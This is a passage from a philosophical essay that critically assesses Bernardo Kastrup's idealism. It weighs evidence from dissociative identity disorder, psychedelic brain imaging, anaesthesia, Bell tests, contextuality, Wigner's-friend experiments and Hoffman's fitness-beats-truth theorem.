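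Alters could produce much of this interference while conscious at different times. For example, one could hide the keys at night and another look for them in the morning. A struggle over what the body does at a given moment is better evidence that two alters are conscious at once, but a single person can also struggle between wanting to get up and wanting to stay in bed.

An alter's claim that she was awake while another was in control is more direct evidence, but she can usually make it only after she regains control. Her memory might be accurate, or the patient might have constructed it to fill a gap, as people do when they remember an event from a photograph. Researchers could check whether she knows what happened while the other was in control. But that knowledge wouldn't show that she was awake, because the patient's brain may have stored the events where both identities could retrieve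 them.

Kastrup faces a further difficulty because he needs alters to be private as well as simultaneous. An alter's ability to describe what another was thinking is the best evidence that she was awake at the time, but it is also evidence that the other's thoughts were not private from her. If she describes only her own thoughts, privacy is intact, but there is nothing to check her report against.

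Kastrup would add that a mental process may be conscious even if the person giving the report is unaware of it. This is possible, but many psychologists would describe the same process as unconscious. Both descriptions allow the process to influence behaviour, so such influence doesn't settle the matter.

A better test would have two alters do different things at once. One might read aloud and answer questions about the text while the other counted faint tones and signalled the total with a hand. If patients did this far better than healthy people and simulators with the same practice, that would strengthen the case for two simultaneous streams of consciousness. If their performance on each task dropped as much as other people's, it would look more like one person dividing her attention. Even much better performance would not be conclusive, because some of the counting might be unconscious.

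### From one brain to the universe

Materialists could accept that the patients contain several conscious subjects, because the alters share one brain, and parts of a brain can become less connected or suppress one another. Waldvogel and colleagues explain the blind states in this way. They suggest that signals from higher areas block visual information in the thalamus or the visual cortex, much as a healthy person's brain suppresses one of two conflicting images when each eye receives a different one. A materialist can say that a brain produces two subjects when its activity is divided in the right way, and therefore that two brains, which are even less connected, produce two people.

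Kastrup can't explain the cosmic division in this way, because in his theory it came before any brain. *Could Multiple Personality Disorder Explain Life, the Universe and Everything?*, which he co-wrote for Scientific American, instead uses the brain evidence to support his theory. It argues that since a patient's dissociation is visible on a brain scan, dissociation in a universal mind should also have a visible appearance, and it proposes that this appearance is life. But the scans show patterns of activity inside an organism that is already alive. They give no reason to expect that a dissociated part of a larger mind would look like a living organism.

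Kastrup himself raises another difference between the cases. People can see and touch each other, but a patient's alters can't. In *The many in our dreams*, Kastrup (2019) replies that a patient lives in an external world, whereas nothing is external to a universal mind, so whatever its alters perceive must happen within it. This removes the inconsistency, but it relies on a further difference between the universe and the patient, and every such difference makes the patient a less reliable guide to the universe.

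It is also uncertain whether a patient's mind was ever one subject that divided, as Kastrup assumes. On one version of the trauma account, early abuse prevents a child from integrating experiences, so the identities would be parts that never came together. That would interest panpsychists more than Kastrup. Bachrach and Huntjens note that nobody has followed the disorder's course from childhood, and Roepke and colleagues found almost no data on children. Evidence that a child's mind was unified before it divided would support Kastrup's description, while evidence of separate parts from the start would undermine it.

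At most, the clinical evidence shows that one brain can house several subjects. To show that a mind can divide without a brain to divide it, Kastrup would need a case in which two alters' experiences were separate with no corresponding separation in the brain. Such a case would be a problem for materialists, but it would also conflict with Kastrup's own account of brain activity. If researchers instead learned to separate and reunite alters by changing particular brain connections, materialists would say the researchers had found the cause of the division, while Kastrup would say they had found what it looks like.

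## Brain imaging, drugs, injury and anaesthesia

The best evidence for materialism is that experience depends on the brain in great detail. Damage to one part of the brain can remove one aspect of a person's experience and leave the rest intact, and a drug that acts on a single type of receptor can change what someone sees within minutes.

A stroke on the right side of the brain often causes neglect, in which people lose awareness of the left half of their surroundings. Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti reported in 1978 that neglect can affect imagination too. They asked two patients from Milan to imagine looking at the city's cathedral from the far side of its square. The patients mainly named buildings on the right. When they imagined standing at the cathedral door and looking back, they named buildings they had just left out. They remembered both sides of the square, but mainly pictured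 the right half of each view.

Psilocybin, the psychedelic in magic mushrooms, acts mainly through the serotonin 2A receptor. *Psilocybin for Treating Psychiatric Disorders* describes an experiment with 26 men in which the drug weakened the brain's electrical response to images, and this weakening was associated with visual distortions and hallucinations. None of these effects appeared when the men took ketanserin, which blocks the receptor, before psilocybin. *Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD* (Becker, Klaiber and colleagues, 2022) reports that ketanserin also reverses the effects of LSD. *PET in neurotherapeutic discovery and development* reports that people rate a psilocybin experience as more intense when the drug occupies more of these receptors.

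In *What Is Consciousness?*, written during a public exchange with Kastrup, the neurologist Steven Novella (2012) concludes from such evidence that the brain causes the mind, though he admits that nobody can yet explain how. In the same exchange, he mentioned that magnetic fields can cause something like an out-of-body experience. Kastrup (2012) found Novella's inference understandable but ill-considered. On Kastrup's theory, the brain is how a person's experience looks from outside, and a drug or a stroke is how one mental process looks when it disturbs another.

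Novella adds that neurons fire before people become aware of the corresponding experience, as expected if brain activity causes experience. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, brain activity began to build up a fraction of a second before people reported deciding to move. Kastrup answers that the decision may have been conscious from the start and that people only found out slightly later that they had made it, which would also fit the timing.

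### Whether idealism predicts the correlations

Kastrup can claim to predict some correlation, since an alter's appearance to others must vary with the experience behind it. But this prediction is so general that it would also hold if people appeared to one another as plain glowing spheres that changed colour with their moods. Richard Carrier, a fierce critic of Kastrup, says the real question is "Why is there even a brain?" Nothing in the idea of an alter implies that it will look like billions of connected cells, or that damage to its right side will remove experiences of the left.

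But materialism alone doesn't imply this either. It implies that experience depends on something physical, which Aristotle could have accepted even though he thought the heart was the organ of sensation. The detailed predictions come from neuroscience, which an idealist can adopt in full, so they don't favour either view.

If someone had an experience with no brain process to account for it, most materialists would be wrong, but Kastrup would not. He told Novella in 2012 that such cases exist and that his own view predicts them. Novella called this "a very weak prediction", because the brain is so complicated and scanners so crude that researchers will always find some mismatch between brain activity and experience. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with Kastrup's claim that brain activity is what experience looks like, which gives him a reason to expect a match.

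### Psilocybin and the quieter brain

The mismatch that Kastrup has relied on most comes from psychedelic research. Carhart-Harris, Erritzoe and colleagues (2012), in *Neural correlates of the psychedelic state as determined by fMRI studies*, injected volunteers with 2 milligrams of psilocybin in a brain scanner. They measured blood flow in 15 people and blood oxygen in another 15. Both usually rise where neurons are more active. The volunteers reported profound changes in consciousness, yet the researchers saw only decreases in blood flow and oxygen, and the largest were in hubs that connect many other regions, such as the thalamus and the cingulate cortex.

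Their colleagues were surprised, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote in *This is Your Brain on Drugs* that it was "utterly unclear" why this state should expand the mind. But the volunteers' experiences still varied with changes in their brains, though in an unexpected direction. The more blood flow fell in the anterior cingulate cortex, the more intense the effects people reported, with a correlation of −0.55.

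Kastrup argued that if experience is brain activity, a much more intense experience should not come with less brain activity. Novella replied that psilocybin might quieten the regions that check whether things are real, so that other regions could produce strange experiences without working any harder. Kastrup objected that the brain would then have to be producing elaborate fantasies all the time, which evolution had no reason to favour. Novella thought it quite likely that the brain constantly produces at least the elements of these fantasies, because people notice so little of what their brains do.

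Kastrup (2016), in *What Neuroimaging of the Psychedelic State Tells Us about the Mind-Body Problem*, conceded that a materialist can expect total activity to fall during a rich experience, since much brain activity is unconscious and some of it suppresses other activity. But he argued that activity must rise in whatever processes constitute the experience. He reasoned that a richer experience contains more information because a person can tell more things apart in it, as when watching fireworks rather than a dark sky. If the experience is nothing but states of the brain, the relevant brain cells must then change state more, or more often. He identified these changes with metabolism and concluded that the scans should have shown a local rise.

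The step from information to metabolism is a mistake, because the information a system carries depends on how many different states it could be in, not on how active it is. Suppose ten neurons either all fire or all stay silent at each moment, with equal chances. They have two possible states, or one bit of information per moment, and on average five neurons fire. Now suppose exactly three of the ten fire at each moment, with every set of three equally likely. They have 120 possible states, or almost seven bits, though only three neurons fire. Fewer neurons also change state from one moment to the next, 4.2 on average instead of 5.

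Real neurons are far more complicated, but the example shows that a richer experience does not have to involve a local rise in activity. A silent neuron can also carry information, much as an unlit warning light does. *Restructuring consciousness* makes this point about psychedelics, arguing that deactivation can be as informative as activation.

Kastrup also compares psychedelic experiences with dreams. Tomoyasu Horikawa's team detected brain activity in sleepers who dreamed of ordinary things such as a bronze statue, so Kastrup asks why a far richer experience should leave no such trace. But the team recognised the dream images from the pattern of activity across visual areas, not from its total amount. A dream is also easier to detect during sleep than a hallucination is in a waking brain, which is already active.

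### Later measurements

Other methods have given different results from the 2012 scans. *Psilocybin as Transformative Fast‐Acting Antidepressant* describes 10 volunteers whose medial prefrontal cortex used more glucose under psilocybin, whereas the 2012 scans showed less blood flow in that region. Carhart-Harris and colleagues knew of an earlier finding of increased glucose use. They suggested that the glucose tracer, which has a half-life of 110 minutes, might pick up a rebound after a short initial drop.

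Later blood-flow measurements have not shown a uniform fall either. According to *Psilocybin-induced changes in cerebral blood flow*, relative flow rose in the hippocampus and part of the frontal lobe and fell elsewhere. Relative flow is a region's share of the total, which can grow while its actual flow shrinks, so these increases don't refute Kastrup. *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect* (Beneš, Páleníček and Horáček, 2025), a review of 71 studies, includes a better counterexample. In one study, people who had taken the psychedelic brew ayahuasca imagined things with their eyes closed, and their primary visual cortex responded as strongly as when their eyes were open. Kastrup also mentioned in a 2016 paper that LSD increased blood flow in the visual cortex, but he set this aside because the researchers warned that the drug might act on blood vessels directly.

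That warning also applies to decreases. Spain, Howarth and colleagues (2015), in *Neurovascular and neuroimaging effects of the hallucinogenic serotonin receptor agonist psilocin*, found that neural responses in rats fell while the blood response to them rose. Zirkel, Isaacson and colleagues (2025), in *Psilocybin Prolongs the Neurovascular Coupling Response in Mouse Visual Cortex*, found that the drug prolonged increases in blood flow without changing how neurons responded to what the mice saw. Carhart-Harris and colleagues had checked for such an effect by asking volunteers to hold their breath, which raises the blood signal, and found no difference between psilocybin and placebo. Blood flow is still an uncertain guide to what neurons do under these drugs.

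Magnetoencephalography avoids the problem by recording the magnetic fields that neurons produce. Kastrup relies on it because it shows reductions, and psilocybin did weaken the brain's rhythms over a wide range of frequencies in 15 men. But the strength of a rhythm depends on how many neurons are active in synchrony, just as a clapping crowd loses its beat if people clap equally often but at different moments. The researchers also traced the change to increased excitability in neurons deep in the cortex, which mainly inhibit others. So Kastrup goes too far when he writes, in *Brain noise doesn't explain consciousness*, that activity increases "nowhere in the brain beyond measurement error".

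Researchers have looked for measures other than total activity that increase with the experience. One is signal diversity, which measures how varied and unpredictable a recording is. It falls when awareness diminishes and rises under psychedelics. In Scientific American's *Misreporting and Confirmation Bias in Psychedelic Research*, Kastrup and the psychologist Edward Kelly object that the rise is tiny compared with the falls, and that randomness is a poor explanation of experiences people find structured and deeply meaningful. Kastrup compares the randomness to television static.

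The objection about the size of the rise is weak, because ordinary waking experience is already very rich and nobody knows how much richer a psychedelic experience is. The objection about structure is stronger, and later studies address it. *An international mega-analysis of psychedelic drug effects on brain circuit function* (2026) combines 11 sets of scans from 267 people who took one of five psychedelics. The most consistent change was that activity in networks for thought and planning became more closely correlated with activity in networks for vision and movement. The larger sample matters because earlier comparisons of small studies had often disagreed.

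Stoliker, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Psychedelics align brain activity with context*, scanned 62 people who had never taken a psychedelic. Each person rested, meditated, listened to music and watched a film, once without psilocybin and once with it. A computer program reduced the activity of 332 brain regions to a path through three dimensions, and the researchers tested how well another program could identify what the person was doing from a point on the path. Under psilocybin, the second program tended to be more accurate for people who reported stronger mystical experiences, with a correlation of 0.64 among the 54 people with usable questionnaires. One participant felt nothing until after the scan, and that person's brain activity looked much as it had without the drug.

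These results show that the quality of the experience varies with organised changes in the brain that measures of total activity don't detect, though they don't explain why the experiences feel as they do. Kastrup can accept the correlation, since he expects the brain to reflect experience, but he can no longer argue that experience becomes richer without a corresponding change in the brain. Kelly had already agreed in *Further Response to the Psychedelic Neuroimaging Researchers* (2018) that this research was at a very early stage.

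### Fainting and G-force blackouts

Kastrup thinks that other losses of brain function expand experience. He cites reports of euphoria, insights and visions in people who fainted through strangulation or hyperventilation. He also cites James and Angela Whinnery, who reviewed 500 blackouts caused by rapid acceleration, which drains blood from the head, and reported "memorable dreams".

Pilots who remember these dreams may have had them while losing consciousness or while blood was returning to the brain, rather than when brain activity was lowest. Novella makes the same objection about near-death experiences, which patients describe only after a long recovery. Researchers could test the timing by playing a sound at a known moment, looking for dreams that include it, and checking a continuous brain recording from that moment. Most materialists could accept a dream at low activity if some organised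 brain activity remained.

The blackouts also raise a problem inside Kastrup's theory. He holds that an organism's metabolism is what its experience looks like, so less metabolism should mean less experience. But he also says that metabolism maintains the boundary around an alter, which seems to become "phenomenally porous" when metabolism slows, so less metabolism should also let more experience in. He gives no rule for which effect should be stronger in a given case. He can therefore explain visions during reduced brain activity by saying that the boundary opened, and a report of no experience by saying that the person forgot it.

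### Anaesthesia and dreamless sleep

General anaesthesia seems to switch consciousness off. Kastrup's theory implies that it doesn't, because an anaesthetised body still metabolises. He points out that people who come round can report only that they remember nothing. Someone may wake up believing they didn't dream and then recall a vivid dream in the afternoon. He also cites Jennifer Windt, Tore Nielsen and Evan Thompson, who argue that experiences other than dreams, such as bodily sensations, can occur in every stage of sleep.

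He is right that remembering nothing is weak evidence of having experienced nothing. Anaesthetists can fasten a tight cuff around a patient's forearm before giving the drug that paralyses the muscles, so that the patient can still move that hand. Robert Sanders and colleagues reported in 2017 that 12 of 260 patients squeezed a hand on request shortly after an anaesthetist put a breathing tube down their throats. Patients who respond this way usually remember nothing about it.

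The same test gives some evidence in the other direction. If the remaining 248 patients had been awake and merely forgetful, many of them would presumably have squeezed too. They might still have been dreaming, but researchers can study dreaming by waking sleepers at different times of night and immediately asking what they were experiencing. Some sleepers report nothing, though they have had hardly any time to forget.

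Kastrup can reply that these sleepers had experiences without metaconsciousness, so they would not have known of them however soon anyone asked. This is as hard to check as his claim about unreportable experiences in the liver, because every test relies on something a person says or does. He maintains that idealism is falsifiable because philosophers should discard it if it can't explain the known facts. But this criterion doesn't identify any observation of an anaesthetised patient that would refute idealism.

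Kastrup's positive evidence is thinner than he suggests. He mentions signs of implicit perception under anaesthesia, in which something a patient doesn't remember perceiving can still affect them later. This shows that the brain processed the stimulus, but whether the patient heard or felt anything is the point in dispute.

He also cites no-report studies as showing that people have experiences they can't report even to themselves. In an ordinary experiment, volunteers press a button to say what they see, which mixes the brain activity of seeing with that of reporting. In a no-report study, researchers infer what a person sees from other signs, such as eye movements. If each eye is shown stripes moving in a different direction, people usually see one set at a time, and their eyes follow it. Researchers can interpret these eye movements only because other people, or the same people earlier,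 reported what they saw. Such studies therefore concern experiences that people could have described if asked, whereas Kastrup needs experiences that nobody could describe, such as those he attributes to the liver.

### Two theories of consciousness in one experiment

Neuroscientists disagree about which brain processes accompany experience. According to global workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain makes information about it available to many other processes, such as memory and speech.

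Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory by starting from features of experience, such as its unity, and asking what a physical system would need in order to have them. He answers that its parts must affect one another so that the whole does more than the parts would separately. The quantity Φ (phi) measures this. To calculate it, one finds the way of cutting the system into parts that makes the least difference, and measures how much power over its own past and future states the system loses. A camera sensor has a Φ of zero because its light detectors work independently, so cutting between them changes nothing. Tononi identifies an experience with the complete structure of causes and effects in a system whose Φ is higher than that of any overlapping system. In people, he expects that system to be mainly towards the back of the cortex.

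Supporters of both theories agreed on a joint test and their predictions before seeing the data. The Cogitate Consortium, which ran the test with neutral researchers, published the results in *Nature* in 2025. The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging and recorded 102 with magnetoencephalography and 34 through electrodes already implanted to treat epilepsy.

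Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as the image was visible. The activity lasted, but the researchers did not find sustained synchrony. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it vanished. Activity there carried information about the kind of image but little about finer details, such as whose face it was, and the second burst was mostly missing.

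All the participants could see the images clearly, so the experiment compared where and when the brain carries information about something a person consciously sees. It did not test why any experience accompanies that information, so materialists and idealists can both accept the results. A group of psychedelic researchers likewise called their own work "entirely irrelevant" to the metaphysical question. Kastrup (2018) replied in *The fix is worse than the problem* that they could not then also claim progress on the mind-body problem. That seems fair, although finding out which brain processes go with which experiences is useful whoever is right about metaphysics.

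Most workspace theorists are materialists, but an idealist could accept their theory as an account of metaconsciousness. Kastrup would find it harder to accept all of integrated information theory. Like idealism, it starts from experience and treats experience as what exists in its own right. But it also holds that only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping systems is conscious, so a universal mind that included a coffee drinker's brain could not be conscious as well as the drinker. Kastrup might say that cosmic consciousness surrounds the drinker without including them. It would then need a high Φ of its own, which is doubtful if, as he thinks, no re-entrant loops span the universe. The 2025 experiment did not test the rule about overlapping systems, so he can reject that rule and still accept everything the researchers observed.

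## Physics experiments and evolutionary models

Brain research leaves open whether a brain, or any other physical object, exists apart from people's perceptions of it. Kastrup thinks quantum physics settles this question. He argues that physical properties don't exist until someone observes them, and that the inanimate universe is one undivided whole. He also relies on Hoffman's and Friston's arguments that perceptions need not resemble their causes.

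### Entanglement and Bell tests

Two particles are entangled when quantum mechanics gives a single description of the pair that can't be split into a description of each. Physicists can entangle two photons, send one to Alice in London and the other to Bob in Sydney, and find that their measurement results are correlated. Correlation alone isn't strange. Someone who finds a left glove in a coat pocket knows that the one at home is the right glove, because each glove was left or right all along. Einstein suspected that entangled particles likewise have hidden properties that quantum mechanics leaves out.

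In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test this. Suppose that Alice and Bob can each measure a photon in one of two ways, and that every result is +1 or −1. If the photons carry their answers with them, each pair has four fixed answers: A and A′ for Alice's two measurements, and B and B′ for Bob's. Now consider this sum:

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is +2 or −2. The sum is therefore +2 or −2 for every pair, and its average can't be more than 2. Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products on each pair, but over many pairs they can estimate the average of each.

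For suitably entangled photons, quantum mechanics predicts an average of 0.71 for each of the first three products and −0.71 for the last. Adding the first three and subtracting the last gives 2.83. Del Santo and Gisin (2026) explain in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* that the limit of 2 still holds if the hidden properties fix only the probabilities of the results. The limit depends on the assumptions that nothing done on one side influences the result on the other (locality) and that Alice and Bob's choices of measurement are independent of the hidden properties.

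Experiments have repeatedly broken the limit. In *The Next Paradigm*, Kastrup (2018) recounts how physicists increased the distance between the detectors from 12 metres in 1981 to more than 10 kilometres in 1998. Teams in Delft, in Vienna and at the American standards institute NIST closed the main loopholes in 2015, according to *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof* (2026). In 2016, about 100,000 volunteers supplied the measurement choices for 13 experiments in the Big Bell Test (*The road of quantum entanglement*, 2026).

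One remaining worry was that results might become definite slowly enough for a signal to cross between the detectors. Agüero, Bourdieu and colleagues (2026), in *Test of the essential collapse-locality loophole*, moved their detectors from 1 metre apart to 24, a distance that light covers in 80 nanoseconds. Bell's sum came to 2.62 at the shorter distance and 2.73 at the longer one, with an uncertainty of 0.07. If the detections had depended on a signal between the detectors, they should have come about 72 nanoseconds later at 24 metres. The researchers found no delay, to within 4 nanoseconds. They assumed that a physical event, not an observer's mind, makes a result definite, so they did not test whether consciousness plays a part.

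Kastrup says that Bell tests rule out the combination of locality and realism, the view that a physical world exists independently of observation. Del Santo and Gisin consider the common phrase "local realism" misleading because it suggests that Bell made a separate assumption about realism. Either way, a materialist can give up locality and keep realism.

### Contextuality

Kastrup therefore relies more on contextuality, which means that the result of a measurement can depend on what else is measured along with it. In 1990 Asher Peres and David Mermin found a simple illustration. It uses nine measurements on a pair of particles, arranged in a grid of three rows and three columns. Each measurement gives +1 or −1, and a physicist can make the three in any row together, or the three in any column. Quantum mechanics predicts that the results in every row multiply to +1, as do those in the first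 two columns, but those in the third column multiply to −1.

No one can fill in the grid with fixed answers, because multiplying all nine would have to give +1 by rows and −1 by columns. So the particles can't be carrying an answer to each question that stays the same whether it is asked with its row or its column. Physicists in Innsbruck confirmed predictions of this kind with trapped ions in 2009.

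Kastrup (2017), in *Making Sense of the Mental Universe*, concludes that measurable physical properties "do not exist before being observed". But the grid excludes only fixed answers that don't depend on the rest of the arrangement. A result might come from the interaction between the particles and the whole apparatus, so a different apparatus could produce a different result. In David Bohm's theory, for example, a wave guides particles that always have definite positions, but the results of other measurements depend on the apparatus.

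Kastrup accepts that theories like Bohm's may survive contextuality, but objects that they add things that predictions don't require. This objection appeals to simplicity and doesn't refute the theories, and the cosmic consciousness he proposes adds no predictions either. In 2025, a team studying how particles tunnel through barriers argued that the speeds it measured don't fit Bohm's theory. If the team is right, materialists lose one option but still have others.

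The context also does not have to include a mind. Kastrup himself says that "Alice" and "Bob" in a 1998 Bell test in Innsbruck were automated devices. The correlations depended on how these devices were set.

### What counts as a measurement

To most physicists, a measurement is an interaction. In the online mathematics magazine Plus, the physicist Tony Short gives the example of a device whose pointer moves right if a particle is on the right and left if it is on the left. If the particle is in a superposition, a state that combines both possibilities, then according to the equations of quantum mechanics the pointer becomes entangled with it, and the pair is in a superposition too. The same happens to a camera that films the pointer. John von Neumann described this chain in the 1930s, and nothing in the equations ends it. The measurement problem is to explain why people nevertheless always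 see the pointer in one place.

In Scientific American's *Coming to Grips with the Implications of Quantum Mechanics*, Kastrup and the physicists Henry Stapp and Menas Kafatos argue that the chain of quantum measurement ends with consciousness. They consider a 1998 experiment at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Electrons that pass through two slits normally form a wave pattern, but they behaved as particles when researchers put a detector at the slits. This suggests that a detector can make a measurement without a conscious observer. The three reply that nobody knows what a detector shows until a person looks, so the whole apparatus might have been in a superposition until then. Their reply is consistent with the experiment, but it would be consistent with any detector result, so it gives no evidence that looking matters.

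The essay's argument about decoherence, the process by which information about a superposition spreads into the surroundings, is stronger. Decoherence explains why large objects don't show wave patterns, but not why one result occurs rather than another. Several interpretations of quantum mechanics fill this gap without giving consciousness any role.

The journal *Nature* asked researchers in quantum physics which interpretation of quantum mechanics they preferred. The table gives the results from Gibney's *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (2025).

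| Interpretation | What happens in a measurement | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | An unfixed property takes a definite value; what counts as a measurement stays vague | 36% |
| Epistemic | Someone's information changes, since the quantum state is only information | 17% |
| Many worlds | The world branches, and each result occurs in some branch | 15% |
| Bohm's theory | A particle that always had a position interacts with the apparatus | 7% |
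| Spontaneous collapse | The superposition ends by itself, almost at once in large objects | 4% |
| Relational | A property takes a value relative to the system that interacts with it | 4% |

SelfAwarePatterns' *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics* reports that 9 per cent of respondents to a *Nature* survey thought a measurement needs a conscious observer. Another 56 per cent thought large-scale surroundings were enough, and 28 per cent thought no observer was necessary. Only 7 per cent of the people contacted replied, and only 24 per cent of those were confident that their preferred interpretation was correct. The poll can't settle whether experiments have forced consciousness into physics, but it found little support for the idea.

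Kastrup prefers the relational interpretation, which the physicist Carlo Rovelli proposed in 1996. On this view, a photon's properties are relative to an observer, much as a car's speed is relative to whoever measures it. For Rovelli, any physical system can be the observer, including a stone. Kastrup replies that a stone has no natural boundary that makes it a separate system. He also argues that relations need something to relate, and that if every physical quantity is a relation, this something can't be physical, so he proposes that it is mind.

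This resembles Russell's point that physics describes only how things behave. If the argument succeeds, there is something that physics doesn't describe, but Kastrup needs a further argument that this something is mental, and a panpsychist could accept the same conclusion. In Voices of VR's *Universal Mind & Quantum Mechanics*, a 2018 interview, he says that experiments have refuted the independent existence of physical properties. A few minutes later, he says of the choice between interpretations of quantum mechanics that "you can't really settle it" by experiment. He is right about this, but it conflicts with his earlier claim, since some of those interpretations include independent physical properties.

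### When the observer is part of the experiment

The physicist Eugene Wigner thought that consciousness ends von Neumann's chain. He imagined a friend who watches for a flash in a sealed laboratory. From outside, Wigner can use quantum mechanics to describe the laboratory and the friend as one system in a superposition. But when he asks whether there was a flash, the friend says that the answer was already definite before he asked. Wigner concluded that the friend's consciousness had settled the outcome. *The original Wigner's-Friend scenarios* (2025) notes that physicists have not generally agreed with him.

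In 2020 Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues proved a theorem based on the Wigner's friend thought experiment. In their version, two friends in separate laboratories each measure one of two entangled particles. Outside each laboratory, another observer either asks what the friend saw or reverses the friend's measurement and measures the particle differently. The theorem has three assumptions.

1. Whatever a friend observes is a fact for everyone, not only for that friend.
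2. The outside observers' choices are independent of what the friends saw.
3. Those choices don't affect distant results.

Together, these assumptions imply that a certain sum of averages, similar to Bell's, can't exceed 6. If quantum mechanics also applies to the friends, the sum can reach 7.345. Bong's team exceeded the limit in an experiment, but it used photons as the friends, and few people would consider a photon an observer.

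Rovelli's followers can give up the first assumption. A disturbing consequence, described in *The Informational Observer in Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2026), is that Wigner may hear the friend report something different from what she thinks she saw. Kastrup accepts that each person has a physical world of their own, which they cannot leave, but argues that cosmic consciousness gives us a reason to expect these worlds to be alike.

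But Kastrup can't easily give up the first assumption. He treats physical properties as relative but minds and their thoughts as absolute, so the friend's experience of a flash is an absolute fact. He can instead argue that quantum mechanics would not apply to the friend in the way the theorem requires, because he holds that living observers end the chain. This commits him to predicting that the sum will never exceed 6 when the friends are conscious.

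This is one of the few places where his theory might conflict with an experiment, but Del Santo and Gisin consider experiments with genuine observers far out of reach. Howard Wiseman and colleagues have proposed using a human-level artificial intelligence on a quantum computer as the friend, and *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (2026) pursues a related idea. Kastrup denies that machines are conscious, so he could dismiss the result of such an experiment.

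### One undivided whole

Kastrup's other argument from quantum physics also starts from von Neumann. He argues that if things become entangled whenever they interact, the entire inanimate universe is one chain with no separate parts. He uses this against panpsychists who begin with particles, and to support a single cosmic mind.

Kastrup leaves living organisms out of the chain because people get definite results. Yet a body consists of the same kinds of atoms as a detector, and *Duality and measurement* (2026) treats the parts of an observer's body as further links. Getting a definite result doesn't show that a person is outside the chain, since the many-worlds interpretation puts people inside it and still implies that each of them will see one result. The *Scientific American* essay also cites superpositions in living tissue as evidence that quantum mechanics applies at every scale. This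 doesn't contradict the exception for organisms, since a piece of tissue is not a whole organism, but it makes the exception look arbitrary.

Even if the universe is one whole, it need not be a mind. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, whom Kastrup cites, argues from entanglement that the universe is more basic than its parts, without mentioning consciousness. Korth (2022), in *Towards a scientifically tenable description of objective idealism*, is sympathetic to idealism but calls quantum holism "first of all a purely theoretical concept". He adds that one could equally cite biological evolution in favour of many minds.

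### Useful perception and true perception

Donald Hoffman's interface theory of perception does not depend on quantum mechanics. He argues that natural selection favours creatures that see what is useful to them, which is rarely what is true. He compares perception to a computer desktop. A file may appear as a blue rectangle, but the file itself, a pattern of switches on a chip, is neither blue nor rectangular.

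Salt shows how useful perception can differ from true perception, because too little and too much are both harmful. Suppose patches of ground contain 1 to 6 units of salt, each amount equally common, with the following values to an animal.

| Units of salt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the animal | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| First creature sees | less | less | less | more | more | more |
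| Second creature sees | bad | bad | good | good | bad | bad |

Each creature comes upon two patches at a time and chooses one. The first creature's perceptions follow the real order of the salt amounts, but they don't help it choose, because the patches it sees as "less" and "more" are each worth 3 on average. The second creature finds at least one "good" patch five times out of nine and gets 6. Otherwise it takes a "bad" one, worth 1.5 on average. Its overall average is 4, so it should outbreed the first, even though it can't tell a patch with hardly any salt from one with the most.

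The outcome depends on each creature having only two perceptions. A third creature that saw all six amounts and knew their values would average 4.33 units. It would lose to the second only if its better eyesight reduced that average by more than a third of a unit.

### The theorem and its critics

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), by Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues, compares two strategies. A "truth" creature takes each sensory signal, infers the single most probable state of the world, and acts on the value of that state. A "fitness-only" creature links each signal to the average value of all the states that might have caused it. Across all ways of assigning values and probabilities to the states of the world, the chance that the fitness-only strategy beats the truth strategy is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of possible perceptions. This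 minimum is 78 per cent for 10 perceptions and 98 per cent for 100.

The mathematics is sound, but the "truth" creature makes oddly poor decisions. Suppose that nine in ten red berries are worth 1 unit and the tenth does 50 units of damage. Any given berry is most likely harmless, so the "truth" creature eats it and loses 4.1 units on average. The "fitness-only" creature leaves it alone, but a creature that accurately saw the berry as probably harmless and possibly deadly would do the same. The "truth" creature loses because it ignores its uncertainty, so its loss is weak evidence about whether accurate perception improves fitness.

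Other critics object that real animals use the same senses for many purposes. If the creatures in the salt example sometimes need as much salt as they can get, perhaps to trade, then at those times the one that sees "more" and "less" collects 4.25 units on average when choosing between two patches. The one that sees "good" and "bad" collects 3.5, which is no better than choosing blindly. Which does better overall depends on how often each need arises. In simulations published in 2022, Marlene Berke and colleagues found that accurate perception evolves when a fixed perceptual system has to serve changing goals. Manolo Martínez argued in 2019 that Hoffman's result holds for creatures that respond to single cues, but that creatures that combine several sources of information do best by first forming a picture of the world.

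The argument also seems to undermine itself. People learned about natural selection by looking at fossils, finches and pigeons, and if perception hides the truth, it is unclear why anyone should trust those observations. Hoffman replies that his theorem relies only on the abstract logic of selection, which applies to anything that copies itself imperfectly and competes, whether or not it is made of DNA. This protects the theorem but not the claim that human senses developed through such a process, because the evidence for that claim comes from biology. The philosopher Jeffrey Bagwell, writing in the journal *Synthese* in 2023, also concluded that Hoffman's scepticism defeats itself.

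A milder version avoids the problem. It holds that perceptions might not resemble their causes but still correspond to them well enough for scientists to learn how those causes behave. Kastrup needs only this version, and he does say that there must be a correspondence. But if there is one, biology is reliable, and so is the rest of science, including the findings that materialists rely on. Most materialists also already accept that nothing in a coffee bean resembles the bitterness we taste.

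### Compressed information

Kastrup takes an argument from Karl Friston, Biswa Sengupta and Gennaro Auletta (2014) about what an organism needs to stay intact. They describe its boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of states through which the inside and outside affect each other. The inner states have to reflect the surroundings well enough for the organism to act, but they also have to stay within a narrow range, or the organism will fall apart. Kastrup writes that an organism that mirrored the world perfectly would dissolve into "an entropic soup". An organism therefore has to represent its surroundings in a compressed code.

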